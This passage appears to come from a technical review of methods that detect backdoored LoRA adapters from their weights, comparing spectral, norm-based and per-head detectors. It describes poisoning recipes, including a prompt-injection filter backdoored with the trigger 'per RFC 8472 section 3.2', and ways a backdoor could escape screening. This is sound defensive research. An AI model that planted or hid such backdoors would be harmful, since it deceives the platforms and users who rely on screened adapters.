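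A threshold a quarter of the way up the gap between clean and poisoned scores would be about 0.25 here. Placing it nearer the clean scores helps catch poisoned adapters that score lower than expected, but risks more false alarms. If the scores overlap, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the earlier example with four clean and four backdoored scores, the thresholds 0.35 and 0.65 tie at J = 0.75. The test catches all four backdoors with one false alarm at 0.35, and misses one backdoor with no false alarms at 0.65. For a platform on which perhaps one adapter in a thousand is backdoored, these outcomes differ greatly. Their experiments did not require this rule, because the clean and poisoned validation scores did not overlap in any of the three model families.

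### Why a backdoor might concentrate an update

The case for the shape statistics depends on the idea that a single strong direction can encode a rule as simple as a backdoor. A formula from Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, makes the idea more concrete. They describe the change that training makes to a matrix as a sum with one term for each token position p in the training data:

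ΔW = g₁h₁ᵀ + g₂h₂ᵀ + …

Here hₚ is the input that the matrix received at that position, and gₚ is the error signal, which determines how the output should move. Suppose ten poisoned examples contain the same trigger and payload, so that h and g are the same vectors each time, both of length one. The ten terms then add up to a matrix with a single nonzero singular value, 10. Ten ordinary examples whose inputs and error signals all point in perpendicular directions would give ten singular values of 1. The largest singular value's share of the total is 1 in the poisoned case and 0.1 in the ordinary one.

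The sum is only a guide to real adapters, because training changes A and B rather than W, and common optimisers rescale each step. Terms from ordinary data can also reinforce one another, for example when every answer in a mathematics dataset ends in the same format. When only 1% of the examples are poisoned, the other 99% may easily produce the strongest direction.

For theoretical support, the first version of the work cites Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, who study a different problem. They start from a base model that already contains a backdoor, train an adapter on clean data, and ask why the backdoor survives. It usually does. In one of their tests on film reviews, a rare-word trigger still worked on 99.7% of inputs after clean adapter training, compared with 77.6% after full fine-tuning. Luong and Chen explain this with a threshold. In a simplified linear model,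 scaling the clean update by a factor s is certain to suppress the backdoor once s exceeds

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here ρ_bd measures how firmly the base model assigns triggered inputs to the attacker's label, and ρ_eff measures how strongly the update supports the correct label, minus the disturbance the trigger causes in the update. The last fraction is the largest singular value of the base matrix divided by that of the update. If this fraction is 20, ρ_bd is 0.5 and ρ_eff is 0.25, the update needs scaling by a factor of 40. Ordinary adapters rarely come near such a threshold, because their singular values are far smaller than those of the base model.

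This result concerns the strength of a clean update on top of a poisoned model. It doesn't imply that poisoned data give an adapter a more concentrated spectrum than clean data do. The first version also cites Tran and colleagues' work on poisoned images, but that work concerns a network's internal activity. The concentration hypothesis therefore depends on measurements of adapters.

### Evidence from the weights

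Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested how well each statistic alone separates clean from poisoned adapters. Norms did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.65. This counts against part of the original idea, the first version's prediction that poisoned updates would be larger overall and have a larger σ₁. Shape statistics did much better, with AUROCs up to 0.979. The best statistic varied by model family.

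The AUROCs ignore direction, because a statistic that is higher for poisoned adapters in one model can be lower for them in another. An AUROC of 0.979 therefore shows that the statistic separates the two groups in that model, but not that the poisoned group is the more concentrated one. If backdoors generally concentrated updates, the direction should be the same in every model, so changes in direction weaken that hypothesis. The logistic regression can still handle them because it learns the sign of each weight from labelled examples.

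Translating the strongest direction into tokens gives the clearest sign of concentration. The attention output matrix adds its result to the model's main stream, so multiplying u₁, the output half of the matrix's strongest direction, by the model's vocabulary matrix gives every token a score. The payload in these experiments contained the word "HACK". For each Llama-3.2-3B adapter, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues recorded the rank of the highest-scoring token in the "HACK" family, or 21 if none was in the top 20. Clean adapters averaged 21.0. Poisoned adapters averaged 20.35 when 1% of the training examples were poisoned, 9.59 at 3%, and 4.75 at 5%.

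This is good evidence because it compares poisoned adapters with each other. More poison made the payload more prominent in the strongest direction, as the hypothesis predicts. But at 1% poison the payload was almost never near the top, so a weak backdoor may not dominate the update.

The decoding method may explain part of the difficulty at 1%. Multiplying u₁ by the vocabulary matrix ignores the effect of the several layers after layer 21. Petrowitsch and colleagues applied an estimate of that effect to such directions, which moved the payload up the list in all twelve of their settings, though most of these were full fine-tunes rather than adapters. They also decoded both u and −u, because the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues counted only the positive side, so they could have missed some payloads unless they fixed the signs beforehand.

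Other work supports a weaker form of the hypothesis. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found that the top singular directions of a weight change often correspond to behaviours that a model has just learned, including backdoors. They kept the top 20 directions of each matrix, which proved useful for a model that someone had poisoned during reinforcement learning so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. In that model, a direction that cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. A backdoor that far down the spectrum would add little to the share of the largest singular value. Harmless habits also appear in the top directions. In commercial instruction-tuned models, they found directions for emoji use, mathematical problem solving and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A highly concentrated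 update may therefore contain only an ordinary speciality.

Late layers seem to show backdoors more clearly than early ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained adapters at different layers and ranks and gave each combination a separability score between 0 and 1. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. Rank mattered less, and at layer 21 the score was 0.61 for rank 8 and 0.75 for rank 32.

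These scores are relative to the tested grid. Each is an average of four quantities, each rescaled so that its lowest value on the grid is 0 and its highest is 1. A score of 0.07 therefore means "near the bottom of this grid", not "almost inseparable". Only one of the four quantities measures the weights. The others come from probes, which are small classifiers that, according to the first version, separate clean from triggered activity inside the running model. The sweep is therefore better evidence of where a backdoor acts than of where a weight-based test can detect it.

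### A perfect score on a narrow benchmark

For each of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the benchmark has 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration, and another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for testing. Half of the poisoned test adapters respond to a rare token and half to a contextual trigger, meaning a particular phrase or pattern. The detector classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

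The first version, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reported 97% accuracy on a benchmark of 500 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Its detector misclassified one of 50 clean test adapters and two of 50 poisoned ones. It used five numbers instead of twenty because it added the four attention updates together before computing the statistics. Adding them lets opposite changes cancel. The sum also has no clear meaning for Llama-3.2-3B, whose key and value matrices have a third as many rows as the query and output matrices. Computing the statistics separately for each matrix avoids both problems.

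The earlier regression gave kurtosis a weight of 0.452 and the share of the largest singular value, σ₁, a weight of 0.353, out of a total of 1.0. Entropy received only 0.042, but it probably isn't useless, since it carries much the same information as the share of σ₁. Kurtosis, the most heavily weighted statistic, is the one that doesn't depend on the spectrum alone. A few unusually large entries can raise it without increasing the share of σ₁, so the earlier detector's success is not simply evidence for the idea of one dominant direction.

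The first version also walks through the calculation for one poisoned adapter, but the numbers cannot all be right. It gives a largest singular value of 8.5 and a share of 0.92, so the other singular values add up to about 0.74. The Frobenius norm could then be at most 8.54, but the stated value is 12.3. Presumably the example was only meant to illustrate the arithmetic, and it is not reliable as a measurement of a typical backdoor.

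Despite the perfect score, fifty clean test adapters per family are too few to establish a low false positive rate. The similarity between the calibration and test adapters is a larger concern. Both sets contain the same two kinds of trigger, and the search for "HACK" tokens suggests that the payload was the same throughout. The experiment shows that the detector recognises new copies of the backdoors it was calibrated on. PEFTGuard could do that too, but its accuracy fell to about 50% on most attacks it was not trained on.

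The clean test adapters also cover a narrow range. The abstract of the first version lists eight sources of clean adapters, including a programming benchmark and a collection of classification tasks, but those used for testing come from only four: the instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and the reading-comprehension questions of SQuADv2. None of them was trained on code or classification, or on a single unusual behavior that might concentrate the update without a backdoor.

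### Whether the two groups had the same tasks

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues name the datasets behind their clean adapters but not those behind the poisoned ones. If the two groups were trained on different tasks, the detector could have learned to tell the tasks apart. This is a realistic worry because spectra contain a lot of information about ordinary training. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024), for example, uses the singular values of image adapters to predict how many images each was trained on. A difference in the amount of data or the number of training steps could also separate the groups.

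The answer affects how to interpret the perfect score. If the poisoned adapters were trained on Alpaca, Dolly, GSM8K and SQuADv2 in the same proportions and with the same settings as the clean test adapters, the detector must have found something that poisoning adds, since neither the task nor the settings could explain the score. But if all the poisoned adapters came from some other dataset, a classifier that merely recognised that dataset would also score 100%.

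In the first version, the poisoning rate cycled through 1%, 3% and 5%. If the current test set follows the same pattern, about a third of its poisoned adapters had a rate of 1%, at which the payload hardly ever appeared in the strongest direction. The detector still caught all of them. It may have picked up a real trace of the backdoor that is too faint to decode into words, or a difference in the training data unrelated to the trigger. Attack success rates would help a little by showing whether these backdoors worked at all, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues don't report any.

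For each of their backdoored models, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The control has seen the trigger but has no backdoor. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. The first was a set of refusal words that they decoded from a backdoored adapter, and the second was the trigger's high rank in a search for inputs that the fine-tuned matrices had learned to respond to. In both cases the method had found a trace of the training data rather than of the hidden rule.

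The equivalent for the twenty-number detector would be a group of clean adapters trained on data in which the rare token appears but changes nothing. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report no such group. If these adapters scored as clean, the case for a backdoor-specific signal would be much stronger. PADBench at least draws its clean and poisoned adapters from the same task datasets. Pitzalis and colleagues found that the earlier five-number design ranked PADBench adapters no better than chance, although the benchmark's attacks and base models are also different.

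### One layer, one rank and one model family at a time

All the adapters in the benchmark have rank 16 and modify only layer 21, so the whole backdoor must be in the layer the screener examines. Public adapters usually modify many layers. Lelle's modified all 28 in a small Qwen model, including the MLP matrices, for which this detector has no statistics. Spreading a backdoor over that many matrices may leave only a weak trace in the attention matrices of layer 21, and an attacker could avoid that layer altogether.

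Rank raises a similar problem. The sweep over ranks 8, 16 and 32 shows that clean and poisoned adapters of the same rank remain distinguishable. It doesn't show that a detector calibrated at rank 16 works at rank 32, and it may not, because the ranges of the features depend on rank. Maximum entropy is 2.77 at rank 16 and 3.47 at rank 32. In a perfectly even spectrum, the largest value's share is 1/16 at rank 16 and 1/32 at rank 32. A clean adapter whose rank differs from the calibration rank could therefore look unusual on both measures, or a poisoned one could look normal. A screener could calibrate separately for every common rank, but this would require more labelled adapters.

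The detector also needs a separate calibration for each model family. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues averaged the five statistics over all the matrices in each of 2,104 adapters and compared the resulting profiles by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite profiles to 1 for profiles that point the same way. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.322 and pairs from different families −0.154, so the base model affected these numbers more than the presence of a backdoor did. Poisoning shifted the profiles consistently within each family, and across families two poisoned or two clean adapters were somewhat more alike than a mixed pair. A detector that transfers between models may therefore be possible, but they found no common region that contains all poisoned adapters. For a new family, the screener has to train and label another set of adapters. At the size of this benchmark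 that means 500 for calibration alone, although single-layer adapters of rank 16 take little compute to train.

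## A single norm statistic and the need for matching reference adapters

The twenty-number detector needs 500 labelled adapters for every model family. Lelle tried a much simpler test that summarises each adapter as a single number and sets the threshold from four clean adapters. On a small Qwen model, every poisoned adapter scored higher than any clean one. On a larger model from the same family, the test did little better than guessing, for reasons that matter to any test that compares a suspect adapter with references.

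### The backdoored filter

The trigger for Lelle's prompt-injection filter is the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Each poisoned example was a copy of a real injection with the trigger added and the label changed. The original stayed in the training set with its correct label, so the adapter could fit both examples only by responding to the trigger.

All adapters in the main experiment had rank 16 and were trained for 200 steps of 16 examples each, or between five and six passes through the data. Because training length didn't depend on the number of poisoned examples, it can't explain a difference between clean and poisoned adapters.

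The trigger always worked with 25 poisoned examples (4.4% of all 571 examples, though Lelle gives 4.2%), but it was unreliable with fewer. Averaged over three random seeds, attack success was about 31% with 15 or 16 poisoned examples, passed 50% at 19, reached 79% at 21, fell to 69% at 22, and exceeded 90% at 23 and 24. Results varied most between seeds at 22, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Lelle attributes this to which injections were poisoned, since the model may learn the trigger better from some than from others. But the same seed also set the adapter's initial weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate the three causes.

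### One number from 196 modules

For each module, meaning each matrix that the adapter modifies, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of the update by the square root of its number of entries:

s = ‖BA‖_F / √(d × k)

Here d and k are the numbers of rows and columns, and s is the root-mean-square entry, or roughly the typical size of a number in the update. For example, the update [3 0; 4 0] has a norm of 5 and four entries, so s = 5/√4 = 2.5. Dividing by √(dk) makes large and small matrices comparable. The test statistic is the standard deviation of s across all 196 modules, so it measures how unevenly the adapter's changes are distributed among them.

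Suppose an adapter has three modules with sizes 1, 2 and 3, which have a standard deviation of 0.82. If the largest grows from 3 to 4, the standard deviation rises to 1.25, but if the smallest grows from 1 to 2, it falls to 0.47. Extra training signal can therefore raise or lower the standard deviation, depending on which modules grow. In the small Qwen model, the updates to the MLP's gate matrices were already the largest on average, and they also grew most under poisoning, so the standard deviation increased.

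Lelle compared 19 summaries of this kind. The spread of sizes had an AUROC of 1.000, and the average size over all modules had an AUROC of 0.983. Most measures of how much an update concentrates in a few singular directions scored between 0.52 and 0.64.

Only four of the 34 adapters in this test were clean, and the other 30 had 15 to 24 poisoned examples each. If poisoning made no difference, the four clean adapters would take the four lowest places about once in 46,000 tries, so luck is not a plausible explanation, even after a search through 19 statistics.

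The threshold is much less reliable than the ranking. Lelle sets it at the highest score among the four clean adapters. By symmetry, a fifth clean adapter from the same recipe has a one in five chance of scoring above all four, so the expected false positive rate is 20%, although the observed rate was zero. Lowering it to 1% with the same rule would take 99 clean reference adapters. The clean scores run from 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119 (all in units of 10⁻⁴), so the gap between them is also small, about a third as wide as the range of the clean scores. Lelle mistakenly describes the gap as about an order of magnitude relative to that range.

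Some adapters outside the 34 make it less clear what the statistic detects. Those trained with three, five and ten poisoned examples scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the highest clean score, although the trigger had no effect on them. The one with ten poisoned examples scored higher than the average adapter with 20, whose backdoor worked most of the time. The statistic may rise when an adapter is trained to fit a few examples that contradict the rest. If so, labelling mistakes in an unpoisoned dataset could raise it too. Lelle trained no clean adapters on mislabelled data, and none on data in which the trigger phrase precedes correctly labelled prompts.

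These results seem to contradict those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, who found that measures of size were the weakest statistics and measures of shape the strongest. The choice of clean adapters may explain much of the disagreement. Their clean adapters were trained on eight datasets, including school mathematics and programming, and the size of an update probably varies more between such tasks than between clean and poisoned versions of one task. Lelle's clean adapters all learned the same task from the same examples in the same number of steps, so a shift of a few percent can be detected.

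The spectral entropy of the MLP updates was lower in poisoned adapters, with an AUROC of 0.917, as expected if a backdoor is one dominant singular direction. Lelle also concludes that the data decisively rule out this idea, but the entropy result makes that conclusion too strong.

### Other sizes, families and ranks

Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B and, with the small model, at ranks 8 and 32. The scores are again in units of 10⁻⁴:

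| Base model and rank | Clean / poisoned adapters | Clean scores | Poisoned scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 3 / 3 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 4 / 30 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 3 / 3 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 4 / 19 | 0.578–0.632 | 0.573–0.642 | 0.645 |

The score fails on the 7B model because it varies more with the random seed than with poisoning. Adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 0.573 and 0.600 whether they had no poisoned examples or 15, while those trained with seed 42 scored between 0.623 and 0.642. On average, poisoning raised the score by 0.005, but the clean adapters had a standard deviation of 0.021. In the small model, the shift was 0.046 and the standard deviation 0.011. Weak backdoors don't explain the failure, because the 7B model learned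 the trigger faster than the small one did. With 15 poisoned examples, average attack success was 96% on the 7B model and 31% on the small one.

More clean adapters would measure this overlap more precisely but would not reduce it. The other statistics did not help much either. The best, the average size of the MLP updates, had an AUROC of 0.697 and caught nine of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the four clean ones. Lelle suggests measuring each adapter's difference from a clean baseline averaged over several seeds. For a single score this can't improve the ranking, since subtracting the same number from every adapter's score leaves their order unchanged. The baseline might help if a screener compared each module with it separately and then combined the differences.

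On Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from another family, the spread of sizes had an AUROC of 0.556, but the average size and three related statistics separated the clean and poisoned adapters perfectly. Lelle takes this to mean that weight-based detection still works on this model with a different statistic. The evidence is weak, because there were only three clean and three poisoned adapters. With groups that small, a useless statistic has a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other, so a search through 19 statistics would turn up about two by chance. Many of the statistics are also closely related, so it is even less surprising that several succeeded together. A screener with only clean reference adapters also wouldn't know which statistic to use on a new model, because finding that out requires backdoored examples.

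Rank causes a simpler problem. Clean and poisoned scores do not overlap at any of the three ranks, but a threshold set at one rank does not work at another. The rank-16 threshold of 1.052 misses all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flags all three clean ones at rank 32. The adapter's configuration file lists its rank, so a screener can use a separate threshold for each rank, set from clean adapters of that rank.

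The configuration file also contains α, which matters because Lelle defines the statistic on BA, without the factor α/r that multiplies BA when the model runs. The experiment kept other settings the same across ranks, so α was presumably 16 throughout. The applied update is then 2BA at rank 8 and BA/2 at rank 32, and on that scale the rank-8 adapters have the largest spread instead of the smallest. References should therefore have the same α as the suspect, or the screener should include α/r in the calculation.

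A change of rank mainly causes problems for tests that apply an absolute threshold to the spectrum's size. Other weight-based tests can still work. When Pitzalis and colleagues left one rank out of training and tested on it, their detector's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every rank from 8 to 1024, and 0.96 at 2048. The detector had been trained on the same attack at many other ranks, and several of its features describe the spectrum's shape rather than its size.

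### Where the backdoor acts

Lelle also asked which parts of the adapter carry the backdoor. In the small Qwen model, MLP updates were on average 1.9% to 2.9% larger in poisoned adapters than in clean ones, depending on the matrix, and attention updates were 0.4% to 1.4% larger. The larger updates need not be the ones that produce the payload, so Lelle tested directly which parts produce it, using activation patching, which replaces part of one model's internal activity with activity recorded from another.

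The experiment used one clean adapter, one trained with 25 poisoned examples, and 30 injections with the trigger in front. Lelle ran the clean adapter on these inputs and recorded the output of one type of matrix, for example the MLP's down matrix, in four consecutive layers. The poisoned adapter then processed the same inputs with the recorded outputs in place of its own. If the attack stops working, the replaced outputs were necessary for it. Sliding the four-layer window through the model shows where the effect is strongest.

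Without patching, the trigger worked on 73.3% of the 30 inputs. Replacing the down outputs in layers 18 to 21 reduced this to 3.3%, or one input. Patching the gate matrix worked best in layers 17 to 20, where it reduced the rate to 10%. Patching the attention value matrix never brought the rate below 46.7%. The MLP in the middle and late layers is therefore essential to this backdoor. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that removing an adapter's MLP part suppressed most of its "Amazon" payload.

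The ranking of individual matrices is harder to interpret. The down matrix produces the output of the whole MLP, so patching it also removes whatever the gate and up matrices contributed, and would have the largest effect even if the poisoned change were entirely in those two. Patching the value matrix in the best window stopped the attack on eight of the 22 inputs where it had worked, although Lelle calls that matrix causally uninvolved. The experiment left out the query, key and output matrices and compared only one pair of adapters.

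Work on other backdoors suggests that attention matters at an earlier stage. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model in which a Latin phrase, planted during the original training, switches the output from English to French. In the first 10% to 20% of the layers, attention heads gather the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position. The signal passes through the middle layers, and the MLP in the last layer turns it into French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) likewise found that a representation of the trigger usually forms in early layers. Both papers study whole models rather than adapters. An adapter works on top of a frozen model that can already recognise a reference to an internet standard, so it may only need to change what the model does after recognising one. This would fit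 Lelle's late MLP layers, though nobody has traced the full path in an adapter.

The location of the signal may also vary between models. Among the MLP matrices, the gate updates grew most in the small Qwen and in Llama, while the up updates grew most in the 7B Qwen. In Llama, the down updates shrank slightly. A detector that uses only attention weights may miss much of the signal in any of these models.

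### Choosing reference adapters

These failures show fairly precisely what reference adapters must share with the suspect adapter. They must have the same rank and α, and the same base model, since clean scores on the 7B Qwen were about 40% lower than on the 1.5B. They must also modify the same matrices, because the statistic measures spread across modules. An adapter that doesn't modify the MLP lacks the gate and up updates, which were the largest in Lelle's adapters, and its score would differ for that reason alone.

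A screener can read all of these properties from the file and match them exactly. *TokenScanner* (2026), a detector for image adapters, uses this kind of matching by comparing a suspect only with clean adapters that modify the same components (the text encoder, the image-generating network or both). It flags a suspect whose score reaches the 90th percentile of those references, so it wrongly flags roughly one in ten clean adapters.

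An adapter's seed, learning rate, number of training steps and training data usually can't be inferred from its weights with any certainty, so the reference adapters should vary in these as much as honest uploads do. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), which concerns image adapters trained on child sexual abuse material, follows this approach with harmless reference adapters, randomising their learning rate, rank and optimiser and keeping adapters for different base models separate.

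Training one clean adapter for the claimed task and subtracting its update from the suspect's can't isolate the backdoor, because the updates also depend heavily on the random seed. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared two adapters that differed only in their seed. Their updates were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, although the changes they made to the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93. This happens because the update BA responds only to the input directions in the rows of A, which start out random and change little during training. Two perpendicular updates of equal length differ by √2 times that length, so the subtraction leaves something larger than the suspect update itself, nearly all of it due to the seed.

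Updates trained from different seeds agree somewhat more in other training set-ups. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports similarities between 0.07 and 0.36 for pairs of seeds, depending on the learning rate. It also finds more agreement in the updates' output directions than in their input directions. Even with this much agreement, a single reference adapter can't show which differences matter. A screener has to compare summary statistics and needs reference adapters from enough seeds to know how much those statistics vary without poisoning.

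The reference adapters should also be trained on a task similar to that of the adapter being screened. Training a reference for the claimed task is easy for a prompt filter with 546 public examples, but much harder for an adapter that is supposed to improve someone's private coding style. If the screener trains the references on whatever data is available, an unusual score may reflect only the difference in task.

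### When a clean adapter looks poisoned

A clean adapter that trained for longer than its references may well fail this test. The update starts at zero because B does, and it grows during training. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes this growth as cumulative. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) measured A and B separately and found that the norm of B rises quickly from small values while the norm of A stays fairly steady.

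If every update in an adapter becomes 1% larger, the standard deviation of their sizes also rises by 1%. The average clean score in the small Qwen model was 1.043 and the threshold was 1.052, so a uniform 1% increase would be enough to flag a typical clean adapter. Adapters from honest uploaders differ by far more than that. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, an adapter trained by reinforcement learning on its own fresh answers had an update about ten times smaller than one trained on fixed examples at the same learning rate. A threshold set using reinforcement learning adapters like the first would flag nearly every adapter trained on fixed examples, while a threshold set using fixed-example adapters could easily miss a poisoned adapter trained by reinforcement learning.

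Unusual data can have a similar effect. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* shows that clean image adapters trained on fewer images have larger update norms, even when all other settings are the same. Salama and colleagues attribute this to faster overfitting. A language adapter trained on a few dozen examples of an odd writing style might therefore have a larger update than the references without containing a backdoor.

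Nobody appears to have measured how often Lelle's statistic wrongly flags clean adapters that were trained longer or on unusual tasks. Lelle never varied the training length or the choice of modules, and names both as limitations. The closest evidence comes from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, who used eight datasets and found that the Frobenius norm was a poor guide to poisoning when clean adapters varied this much. This suggests that ordinary variation can hide poisoning's effect on the norm, but it doesn't give a false positive rate for longer training or unusual tasks.

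The ratio of attention to MLP update size would avoid part of the problem, because it stays the same if all updates grow by the same factor. It reached an AUROC of 0.992 on the small Qwen model at rank 16, but fell to 0.778 at rank 8, 0.667 at rank 32 and 0.526 on the 7B model. Longer training or an unusual task could also change the ratio. Testing either statistic would require a set of clean adapters with different training lengths and tasks, which is a modest experiment for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a few hundred training steps per adapter.

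## Testing detectors on attacks they have not seen

A screener can read an adapter's rank and base model from its files and choose matching references, but can't tell from the files what kind of backdoor to look for. The attacker chooses the trigger, payload, task and share of poisoned data, and can combine them in a way nobody has published. A detector trained on labelled examples will eventually encounter an attack that its examples don't cover. Pitzalis and colleagues designed their detector, Z-PEFT, for this situation and compared it with PEFTGuard and the five-number version of the spectral detector. Z-PEFT was best at ranking unseen attacks, but the test conditions disadvantaged both older methods, and Z-PEFT failed on some adapters.

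### Leaving out one condition at a time

PEFTGuard's near-perfect scores came from separate classifiers for each combination of dataset and attack. A screener can't know which classifier to use, so Pitzalis and colleagues argue for a single detector that covers all conditions, meaning all combinations of base model, task, attack, training method and rank.

Researchers test detectors on unseen attacks by training them on several conditions and scoring adapters from a condition they left out. If a detector has learned something that backdoors have in common, it should still rank the new adapters well. If it has learned only the traces of particular triggers, its AUROC should fall towards 0.5. PADBench suits this test because it contains many conditions. Pitzalis and colleagues left out each of the four attacks on news-sorting adapters in turn, and did the same with each rank and each adapter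 method. They also trained on a mixed pool of tasks, attacks, methods and ranks, leaving out one part at a time.

All of Z-PEFT's tests on unseen attacks use Llama-2-7B. Tests on four other base models cover only conditions that were in the detector's training data, and no test uses a base model that was left out of training. As with PEFTGuard, the size of Z-PEFT's input depends on the base model, so a model of a different shape needs a new detector.

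### Sixteen numbers for every attention head

Each layer of Llama-2-7B has 32 attention heads, and each head has its own 128 rows of the query matrix and of the value matrix. Z-PEFT splits the updates in the same way. The update for head h is

ΔW_h = B_h A

where B_h consists of the rows of B that belong to that head. All heads share A. Z-PEFT finds the singular values of each small update with the usual QR shortcut, once for the query matrix, once for the value matrix, and once for the sum of the two. It then reduces each spectrum to 16 numbers:

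- the eight largest singular values
- the energy, σ₁² + σ₂² + …
- the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the energy
- the sum of the singular values
- the stable rank, which is the energy divided by σ₁²
- the spectral entropy H
- the effective rank, e^H
- the largest value's share of the sum
- the excess kurtosis of the singular values, which is their kurtosis minus 3

Stable rank and effective rank both estimate how many directions an update uses, but effective rank gives more weight to weak directions. The concentrated spectrum from the earlier example, (8, 1, 0.5, 0.5), has a stable rank of 65.5/64 = 1.02 and an effective rank of 2.0. Adding fifty singular values of 0.1 raises the effective rank to 11.2 but the stable rank only to 1.03, because stable rank squares the singular values, which makes small ones negligible. A faint background of ordinary training could therefore mask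 a dominant direction in the effective rank but not in the stable rank.

Some of the 16 numbers repeat information in another form. The energy is the square of the norm, and the effective rank is a function of the entropy. The repetition is still useful because a logistic regression can only add up weighted inputs, and with both forms it can fit a curve.

Computing a separate spectrum for each head can reveal a change that is hard to see in the spectrum of the whole matrix. Suppose each of the 32 heads has four singular values of 1, all with perpendicular input directions, so that the whole matrix has 128 singular values of 1. A backdoor then changes one head's singular values to (4, 0, 0, 0). In that head, the largest value's share of the total rises from 25% to 100%, and the stable rank falls from 4 to 1. In the whole matrix, the largest value's share rises only from 0.8% to 3.1%, and the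 entropy falls only from 4.85 to 4.81. Ordinary variation between clean adapters could easily hide such small shifts.

Z-PEFT represents each adapter as 49,152 numbers (32 layers × 32 heads × 3 spectra per head × 16 numbers per spectrum), standardises them and feeds them to a logistic regression. The main experiment had only 850 training adapters, far fewer than the regression's coefficients, so an unrestricted regression could probably have fitted even random labels. Pitzalis and colleagues therefore penalise large coefficients. They choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly training on most of the training set and testing on the rest. This tunes the detector for attacks in the training set, and the best penalty for an unseen attack may be different.

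They divided each of the regression's predictions among its inputs to see which mattered most. The shape of the spectrum mattered more than its size, as it did for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Entropy, kurtosis, the two rank measures and the largest singular value's share accounted for most of the scores, while norms and individual singular values contributed less. The value matrix contributed more than the query matrix. The evidence was spread over many layers and heads, and none dominated, so real backdoors in PADBench don't much resemble the one-head example above.

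### Results on the four news attacks

In the main comparison, Pitzalis and colleagues trained each detector on three of the four news attacks and tested it on the fourth. The table gives AUROC.

| Attack left out | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard (24-hour limit) | Five-number spectral detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Grammar | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
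| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |
| Mean | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

Training on several attacks helped Z-PEFT. When it trained on only one, its average AUROC on the other three was 0.872, and the weakest transfer, between the grammar and rare-word attacks, was 0.601. Training on the best single attack for each target would have worked as well as training on three, but a screener would not know in advance which attack that was.

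Z-PEFT also beat PEFTGuard's average of 0.815 in the single-attack tests. This comparison is fairer to PEFTGuard than the one in the table because it uses the results Sun and colleagues published, which were obtained without a time limit. Pitzalis and colleagues appear to have swapped the training and test attacks when they copied those results. Swapping them doesn't change the averages, and Z-PEFT leads in eight of the twelve transfers either way.

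### Why the older detectors did badly

The spectral detector's mean AUROC on unseen attacks was 0.47, but it did almost as badly on familiar ones, so the low mean is little evidence that unseen attacks are harder to detect. When trained and tested on the same attack, it scored 0.452 for the rare word, 0.413 for grammar and 0.640 for biblical style. The five numbers it uses evidently don't separate clean from backdoored adapters in this collection.

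This probably has several causes. The detector reads only layer 21, but a PADBench backdoor can spread over 32 layers. The detector also adds up four attention updates, but PADBench adapters include only two of them. The news adapters have rank 256 rather than 16, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues warned that at higher ranks the backdoor blends into the rest of the update. Nobody seems to have tested the newer version of their detector, which uses twenty numbers, on PADBench.

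PEFTGuard's problem was mostly computing time. One adapter's full updates take about 4 GiB, so the 850 training adapters would need 3.3 TiB of memory, but the machines had only about 120 GiB. Pitzalis and colleagues therefore had to reload every adapter on each pass through the data, and PEFTGuard completed almost three passes in 24 hours. They list processor cores and memory but no graphics processors, which would normally speed up a convolutional network considerably.

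PEFTGuard seems to have needed more training. On all four attacks, the time-limited version scored below the best published classifier trained on just one other attack. Sun and colleagues' own version for unseen attacks, which uses contrastive training and three fused classifiers, had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the same four attacks, slightly above Z-PEFT's 0.94. On the grammar attack, it scored 0.993 to Z-PEFT's 0.910. The 0.02 gap in the means isn't meaningful, because the two sets of experiments may have divided the adapters differently, but Z-PEFT's large lead in the table depends on the time limit.

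### What each detector costs

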